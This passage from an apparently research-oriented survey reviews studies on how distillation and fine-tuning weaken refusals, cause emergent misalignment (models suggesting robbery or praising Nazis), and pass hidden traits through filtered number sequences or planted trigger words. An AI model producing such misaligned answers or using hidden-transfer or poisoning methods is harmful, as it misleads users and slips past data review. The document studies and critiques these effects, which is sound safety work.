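Selecting the data made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been before distillation, and cut Gemma's loss of safety by more than half. If boundary refusals were the reason, the result would fit the earlier finding that harmless examples can weaken refusals by teaching a model to engage with requests it would otherwise decline.

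The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing boundary refusals, though, because it also removed the "neither" group. That group, meant for replies that were invalid or complied with the harmful request, contained 2,734 examples. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 openly harmful examples to undo most of Llama 2's refusals, so if even a small fraction of the 2,734 were harmful, removing them could explain much of the improvement. The training set also shrank by 43%, so the model received fewer updates. Two more training runs would have helped: one without the "neither" group but with the boundary refusals, and one on a random 57% of all the replies.

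The definition of a boundary refusal also mixes a reply's content with its format, and either could weaken the model's safety. Under the sorting instructions, lists, bullet points and maths questions counted as signs of a boundary refusal, because He and colleagues had found that such formats weaken refusals.

It is also unclear whether the students trained on simple refusals would be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested them on harmful prompts and maths problems, but not on harmless questions that sound dangerous. After training on thousands of short refusals, the students might refuse those questions too, just as the models trained on refusals in *Safety Offset Learning* refused most harmless requests. Removing boundary refusals could make over-refusal worse, because those examples show how to discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help.

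### A medical teacher with little safety to pass on

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens when a specialised model is copied through its text output. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public collections to the medical model Meditron-7B. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 randomly selected answers for three passes, using rank-8 LoRA. The training data contained no harmful requests.

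The researchers tested the student with 50 harmful medical requests they had written in ten categories, such as drug misuse, self-harm and bioterrorism. Llama Guard labelled 43 of the student's replies (86%) unsafe, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the untuned Llama. The student also did worst on 5,000 machine-written variants of such requests, but by a smaller margin. Its replies were unsafe 65.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the teacher and 47.7% for the untuned model.

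Jahan and Sun conclude that the student acquired Meditron's medical ability but not its safety. But Meditron wasn't safe to begin with, since it gave unsafe replies to 66% of harmful requests (33 of 50). Another of their measurements makes it look safer, with Meditron failing to refuse only 14% of the requests (7 of 50). Together, the two figures would mean that at least 26 refusals were unsafe. Some of these "refusals" were probably answers with a warning attached. When asked how to fake a heart attack, for example, Meditron replied that it was possible but unethical.

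The starting model may have had even less safety training. Jahan and Sun call it "LLaMA-3 8B base", the usual name for the raw pre-trained version, and it failed to refuse 78% of the requests. Its unsafe rate was lower, at 46%, possibly because some replies wandered off topic or lacked useful detail. If it was the raw version, it had no safety training to lose. Training on 25,000 medical answers would teach such a model to answer medical questions directly, including harmful ones, which would raise the unsafe rate without removing any learned refusals.

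The student may have inherited unsafe behaviour from its teacher, Meditron. The labels on their replies differed for only ten prompts, and the student had ten more unsafe replies, so it must have replied unsafely to all 33 prompts where Meditron did. This overlap would be unlikely if the two sets of failures were unrelated, but it doesn't prove that the student copied Meditron's failures, because some requests are easier to answer than others.

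The evidence that medical ability carried over is also weak. Jahan and Sun compared the wording and meaning of the models' answers to harmless medical questions, but not their accuracy. On the main measure of similarity in meaning, distillation made the student less like its teacher. The student scored 0.42 against the teacher, while the untuned Llama scored 0.50. The student's answers were closest to those of the untuned Llama, at 0.54.

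Training on more answers seemed to increase the harm. The unsafe rate was 76% with 5,000 answers and 86% with 10,000. The comparison gives no safety figure for 25,000 answers, so the main result of 86% may come from the 10,000-answer training set. The experiment supports the conclusion that training on harmless medical answers can make a poorly protected model more likely to answer harmful medical questions, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

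### Probabilities compared with text

If a student model can learn its teacher's refusals from harmless prompts at all, it should learn them better from soft targets than from text, because a single saved answer rarely shows that the teacher might have refused.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using an artificial refusal habit. They trained teachers to reply with a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained a trigger. The most effective trigger combined common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". They then distilled the teachers on Dolly prompts without giving the students any examples of the habit. The teachers refused at least 99% of prompts with the trigger, and the table shows how often the students did.

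| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | After response distillation | After soft-target distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

The prompts were the same, so the difference comes from the kind of training signal. Training on text alone passed on almost none of the habit of refusing. Training on soft targets passed it to every student, but less completely to the smaller ones. These students learned to refuse without seeing a refusal, much as Hinton and colleagues' small network learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one.

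The results for knowledge were different. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on a set of difficult science questions and distilled them in the same two ways. The students' average accuracy on the questions rose by 4.8 percentage points with either method. A student that trains only on a teacher's text might therefore gain some of the teacher's knowledge without learning the teacher's rules about when to refuse.

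But the habit was much simpler than real safety training. It consisted of one fixed sentence, and the words that triggered it were common in the training prompts, so the teacher's probability of refusing may have risen slightly whenever one of them appeared. Harmful requests have less in common with Dolly's questions, so a safe teacher would probably give refusals almost no probability on most of Dolly, leaving little for the student to copy. This could explain why soft targets passed on the artificial refusals but didn't protect the students in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment.

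*To distill or not to distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, compared how several distillation methods affect ordinary safety. According to Zhang and colleagues, who cite it under that title, both soft-target and response distillation weakened safety, and the loss was about 50% greater when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. The submission links the loss to greater uncertainty over individual tokens during safety tests and to drift in the meaning of the student's answers.

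This result needn't conflict with the result for the artificial habit. Soft targets carry more information about how the teacher responds to each training prompt, so they should pass on refusals where the teacher's probabilities contain them. But they could also train the student more strongly to comply on prompts that the teacher readily answers. To test this, researchers would need to distil one safe teacher into one student by both methods, first on harmless prompts and then on a mixture that includes harmful ones.

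### When refusals pass to the student

The students that became safer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, had trained on harmful prompts with clear refusals. Their unsafe rates of 5.9% and 4.0% were close to o1-mini's 3.1%. No student in these experiments became much safer by training on harmless prompts alone. The source of the training text may also affect how long the refusals last. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?*, safety acquired from a teacher better survived later training on school maths when the student had trained on its own text rather than the teacher's.

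The choice of starting model seems to matter as much as the data. Gemma 2 2B lost the most safety in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, and it was the only one of the three students that still became less safe after training on simple refusals. It also had the largest rise on SORRY-Bench among Budathoki and colleagues' students, and it became much less safe when Paramkusham trained it on Anthropic's preferred replies. These experiments used different data and tests, so the weakness probably lies in the model's original safety training.

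Small size is a less convincing explanation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on larger models, using all of o1-mini's replies, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 12B and from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama 2 13B, but by less than a percentage point for Qwen3 14B. Full fine-tuning made little difference for Gemma 2 2B, which gave 19.8% unsafe replies, compared with 21.6% with LoRA.

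Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also trace students' unsafe replies to behaviour already present in the models from which the students started. The students had learned from stronger models to reason about safety before answering, but a gap between them and their teachers remained.

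## Experiments in which a model acquires new faults

Some training makes a model suggest harmful acts in response to innocent requests, which is a different fault from no longer refusing harmful ones. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Harmful answers to harmless questions and compliance with harmful requests can each appear without the other. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice until it showed the first fault, but they saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report the reverse in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had trained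 to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but nearly all were of a few narrow kinds, and the model wasn't malicious in general.

Researchers have found two ways for a model to pick up new faults. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow, flawed data starts to behave harmfully in a broad range of situations. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it.

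### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

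How often this happened depends on the questions asked. The usual figure of 20% comes from eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues chose after the fact because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Two control datasets help to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the answer implies bad intentions. Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching dataset could also cause misalignment. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time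 when the test questions were surrounded by similar classroom wording, and almost never without that wording. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

The original result has been reproduced in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the result in GPT-4o. Only two of their 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. This evidence suggests that training a small model on insecure code is unlikely to make it malicious.

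### Bad advice and small models

Training small models on bad advice does more harm than training them on bad code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) used three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and found emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. A rank-1 LoRA update to a single weight matrix could be enough to cause misalignment. The rates vary a lot between models, though. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, cites rates below 10% for the Llama and Gemma models that Turner and colleagues trained on the sports advice.

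When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. Part of this may be ordinary learning, because their test covers harm and human safety, which is close to what the models had just learned to be reckless about. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, which is better evidence that the misbehaviour spread.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They removed every test question that belonged to the training field, so a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, couldn't score as misaligned just for repeating it. They also counted refusals separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and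 these copies showed almost no new misbehaviour. Because the prompts and training settings were identical, this is strong evidence that the content of the answers causes the new misbehaviour.

Small models can develop emergent misalignment. There is little sign that they are more at risk than larger ones, but the evidence on whether they are less at risk is mixed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, larger models got much worse than smaller ones (a correlation of 0.90 between size and damage). They also cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training, compared with at most 9% for the 8-billion version. But another study they cite, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found a trend in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant.

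### The persona account

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations to find out why training on wrong advice about cars could lead a model to suggest bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a very large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. They compared the features before and after training the model on bad advice in fields such as health, law and personal finance.

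One feature controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

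Their explanation is that pre-training on web text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. If the training answers are all bad advice, strengthening the imitation of a malicious speaker lowers the loss quickly. That speaker also behaves badly on other subjects, so the misbehaviour spreads. This explanation doesn't depend on refusals, and the version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse became about as misaligned from the bad advice as the ordinary version did.

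*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web documents that most resembled these features included many stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the starting model's activations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. After training, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. The same content caused about half as much misalignment when presented as code instead of advice.

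Their hardest result to reconcile with the persona account comes from one OLMo model. They trained one copy on insecure code, extracted the direction in its activations associated with misalignment, and removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice. If both copies had acquired the same persona, this should have lowered the second copy's misalignment rate, but the rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

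These results are evidence against a single persona that takes over in every context. They fit better with personas that depend on cues in the prompt, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own experiments. Either way, this is a problem for specialised models, because most users ask about the field the model was trained on, where the misbehaviour should be strongest.

### How much bad data it takes

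Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. The toxic persona feature grew more active when just 5% of the data was bad, a level at which no misaligned answers appeared, so it might serve as an early warning.

They also trained models on real human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths questions. Some models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%. This is reassuring for developers who train on imperfect records from their own field, although the human datasets didn't include bad medical advice.

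Training on harmless but odd data can have a small effect on alignment. *Position* reports training on two sets of unusual preferences, one about art and music and the other scatological. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the art and music set and 4.5% after training on the scatological set. The experimenters discarded nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers in the art and music case as incoherent, so general damage to the model may explain part of the result.

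A small amount of good data seems to reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Later experiments suggest this recovery is less complete than it looked. Rao and colleagues also saw their financial model recover quickly after only 40 examples of good advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, so the model may have been reacting to a change of style.

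Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good data into training can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Adding the helpful data after the insecure code worked better, with a rate of 0.41% under the Python instruction after 10,000 helpful examples.

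Correcting bad examples may work better than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers as good ones cut misalignment by 9 percentage points, while deleting a quarter made no clear difference. Another option is to stop training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before they became misaligned. With medical advice, the misalignment came much earlier, and stopping in time always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned.

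Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely when a hospital or bank trains a model on material that experts have checked. It becomes plausible if a large share of the answers is wrong in a consistent way, which could happen if a poor model wrote them or an attacker planted them. Such data is far less common than harmless data, which is the usual cause of lost refusals.

### A preference hidden in numbers

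Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and largely repeats their procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction, but it says "cat" much more often than before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal.

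Cloud and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B. They also found that misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way. The signal appears to sit in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When researchers left those tokens out of training, most of the transfer disappeared.

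A student model may still acquire a trait after every mention of it has been filtered out of the training data. A person reading the data would find nothing wrong, unlike in cases where the student visibly copies its teacher's answers.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights $\theta_0$, and that training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the distillation prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\varepsilon$. If the loss is half the squared difference, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

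$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\varepsilon$$

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

$$\varepsilon^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the teacher's outputs on these prompts have changed at all, the step moves the student partly in the same direction as the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

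In an invented example, a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both set to 0. The model's answer to a number prompt is $a + b$, and its preference for owls is $a$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $a$ to 1, which also changes its number answer to 1. The student is then trained to give that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so both rise to 0.5. The student now gives the same number as the teacher and has half its preference for owls.

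Now suppose the student is a different model, in which fondness for owls is $a - b$. The same training again raises both weights to 0.5, but the fondness stays at 0. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this case, because the same change in weights can affect the student's behaviour differently from the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs that had no role in the task and trained one copy, the teacher, to recognise digits. They then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned something about digits even though its training included no images of them.

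The theorem covers only a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same alignment later in training, when the student's weights have moved. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher whose weights have moved far from the shared start may pass on a smaller fraction of its change.

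### Transfer between different models

In most tests, traits pass poorly between models with different starting weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters in words, which language models often do badly. A student built from the same Qwen model then trained on the teacher's answers to general Alpaca instructions, and its counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. The accuracy of a student from another family, Nemotron, went from 9.8% to 9.5%.

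Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the barrier isn't absolute. They used raw pre-trained models, most with only 160 million parameters, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal for those students only.

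| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

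Some transfer occurred in every row, but it was tiny compared with transfer within one model. Most distillation into small models resembles the lower rows, because a small student can't have the same weights as a larger teacher.

Even within one model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the standing instruction in the prompt. From a starting rate of 8.9%, a Qwen student of a teacher with a preference for wolves went on to mention wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test left it out. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

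*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that full fine-tuning failed to pass on traits in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is still an overstatement, because Tang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did pass on traits in a small Pythia model. An effect that occurs mainly with LoRA would still matter to developers of small specialised models, because they usually use LoRA.

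### Teachers with weakened refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak refusals can pass from a teacher model to a student through harmless data. They weakened the refusals of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting the refusal direction from the models' activations, at five strengths. Each weakened model then answered harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000, and the researchers used LoRA to train an unmodified copy of the same model on the answers. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, leaving out the weakest setting, which changed little.

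| Strength of weakening | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the highest strength, the Qwen teacher was 88 points worse than before and its student was 54 points worse than the control student, so 61% of the damage passed to the student. For Llama, the share was 32%, and 19% of the teacher's outputs at that setting were garbled.

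Konig and colleagues describe a threshold in Llama, whose students stayed safe until the teacher was badly compromised, and steadier transfer in Qwen. However, the Llama teacher jumped from 45% to 94% between two settings, so the student's apparent threshold could be a smooth but steep rise. The difference between the families looks better supported, since a Qwen teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%, while a Llama teacher at 45% produced one at only 5%.

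It is also uncertain how subliminal this transfer was. A teacher with weakened refusals may answer harmless questions with fewer warnings or more eager openings, and a student could learn compliance from those visible features. Konig and colleagues removed repetitive and failed answers but didn't control for tone. They also didn't weaken a teacher along a random direction for comparison. That comparison would show whether the refusal direction in particular mattered.

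Few developers would sabotage a teacher model on purpose, but a company could do a milder version by accident. Fine-tuning a chat model on the company's documents might make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and the company might then use that model to write training data for another copy of the original chat model.

### A censored teacher

CTGT, a company that sells specialised financial models, tested a more ordinary case in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids topics sensitive in China or softens its answers about them, to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. It then checked whether GPT-OSS-120B had picked up the same censorship.

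Their test pairs each sensitive question with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese topics than on their counterparts. GPT-OSS's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after, which is not a meaningful change. Another 76 pairs covered economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. With both sets combined, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, and GPT-OSS's was below 4 both before and after training.

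CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, but it published its prompts and evaluation code, so others can check the work. The theorem would also lead us to expect this result, since the teacher and student came from different companies and had different starting weights. Financial problems rarely prompted the teacher to censor its answers openly, so the visible text also contained little censorship for the student to copy. The experiment provides little evidence about a student that starts from the same model as its teacher, and it measured political censorship, not refusals of harmful requests.

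Subliminal learning is thus a minor risk for a developer who distils a large model into an unrelated small one, and faults visible in the teacher's answers deserve more attention. The risk is greater when teacher and student are copies of the same model. It may also be greater for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Imprinting* (2026) cites an experiment in which unwanted behaviour passed from one model family to another through an agent's records of its work, even after researchers had cleaned those records.

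## Released models compared with the models they came from

Training experiments show what can happen to a model's refusals, but they don't measure how much safety is missing from the specialised models people download. To measure that, researchers send the same harmful requests to a released model and to the general model it came from. Some studies, including *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), also use harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

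These comparisons test real products, whose developers chose the data and settings to make a useful model. However, researchers don't control the training. Developers seldom publish all their training data, and they often change the subject, answer format, prompt template and training method at once. If the released model is less safe, researchers can't tell which change was responsible.

It can also be unclear which model a released model should be compared with. The starting model may have been a pre-trained version with no safety training, as in Jahan and Sun's experiment, rather than the chat version with almost the same name. At least two of the comparisons below probably have this problem.

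### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These smaller models are old now, but researchers have studied them more closely than most released distillations, and other developers have built on them. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted 608 fine-tuned versions of the smallest one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

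DeepSeek trained R1, the teacher model, for safety in its last round of reinforcement learning. According to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and the reward covered the chain of thought as well as the final answer. The student models distilled from R1 went through no reinforcement learning. As Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples written by R1 and documents no safety training for them. Any caution they have must come from their starting models or from R1's text.

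*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model it came from. The table gives the share of each model's responses that GPT-4o labelled safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student (70B) | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
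| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| 500 attempts to misuse a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| 200 phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama on every test, although Llama already showed almost no safety in the phishing conversations. The student was also less safe than R1 on AIR-Bench and the code-interpreter test, so copying R1's behaviour can't explain the whole loss. Some of it probably comes from the fine-tuning itself.

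The averages hide large differences between subjects. On AIR-Bench, Llama was more than 20 points safer than the student on security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. The student's losses in safety didn't come with a greater willingness to answer harmless questions. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama.

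The student's unsafe answers were also more helpful, according to two reward models. Zhou and colleagues used these to compare the two models' answers to AIR-Bench questions that both had answered unsafely. In the phishing test, the student's score for manipulating the victim rose from 1.61 to 1.96 on a scale of 0 to 5. An attack success rate would not show this change, because it counts vague and detailed harmful answers equally.

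### The same students tested in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students. They work at the telecommunications company China Unicom and are not the team that distilled o1-mini. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could recognise risky content. The other used risky questions that a model should refuse, ideally while offering constructive guidance, which the researchers counted as a responsible answer. The table compares each student with the chat model the researchers took to be its starting model.

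| Student | Recognises risk: chat model | Student | Responsible answers: chat model | Student | Harmful answers: chat model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 49.2% | 47.1% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 62.2% | 49.0% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 44.7% | 50.8% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 63.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
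| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 52.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The results from Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom are mixed, although they conclude that distillation made the models less safe. On average, recognition of risk fell by about two points and the refusal rate by one, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. Only the 14B and 32B Qwen models gave more harmful answers after distillation, and their rates stayed very low. The clearest loss was on discrimination. All six distilled models got worse at recognising it, by up to 25 points, and refused fewer questions about it.

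Two student models got better at recognising risk. The researchers suggest that these models had known little Chinese or had trained mainly on mathematics, and that R1's examples made up for this. If so, the test partly measured skill in Chinese.

The comparison may also use the wrong starting models for two of the students. The China Unicom team lists the chat version as the starting model for every student, but Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the 8B student as a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B student as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B, without the "Instruct" that marks the chat versions. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, the table compares these two students with chat models trained separately from the same raw models, so it can't show whether distillation made either student less safe.

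The 70B student is a better test because Zhou and colleagues and the China Unicom team both name the Llama 3.3 70B chat model as its starting point. The student was less safe than that model on every English test. Its results in Chinese were mixed. It was worse at recognising risk, but it refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers.

### How the students decide

A model that reasons before answering could decide to refuse at any point in its chain of thought. To find where this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains of thought off after each sentence and had the model finish them ten times from each point. They used prompts for which the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, depending on its reasoning.

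The first sentence of the 8B Llama student's reasoning often determined whether it refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, the researchers supplied different opening sentences and scored 15 continuations of each from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The average score was 0.00 when the reasoning began with "someone is asking me how" and 0.98 when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might". The 7B Qwen student averaged 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two openings.

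The two students were built from different companies' models but shared a teacher, R1, so they may have learned these associations from its text. If so, some of R1's refusals passed to them in a fragile form. Whether the chat models in the earlier experiments refused depended heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, while for these students it seems to depend on the first sentence of their reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which learned during training to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

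### China Unicom's repair

The China Unicom team then tried to make R1 and all six students safer through full fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples, which combined safety instructions with samples of step-by-step reasoning. The table gives averages for the six students.

| Models | Recognises risk | Refuses | Responsible answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
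| Students | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Repaired students | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

On average, the repaired students did better than the original chat models on all four measures. For all seven repaired models, the paper's text gives a gain of 18.39 points in refusals, but its table shows 8.39. Reasoning ability changed little. Scores on programming problems fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and the largest drop on a mathematics test was 3.1 points.

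The safety examples covered some of the same subjects as the test, including discrimination, where the gains were largest, so it is harder to tell how far the improvement extends. The team also didn't check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests, a problem seen with other repairs. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two repaired versions of the 7B Qwen student. Both were completely safe when a harmful request appeared openly in a long text, but less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The share of harmless prompts they refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one repair and to 36.4% with the other. RealSafe-R1 is another attempt to repair these students.

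### Newer distilled models

Research from 2026 still finds that the R1 students are unusually weak on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared many models on five collections of requests and reported that simple distillation for reasoning caused a "systematic degradation of safety alignment". Reasoning models in general were among the safer models tested, so their long chain of thought is probably not the main problem.

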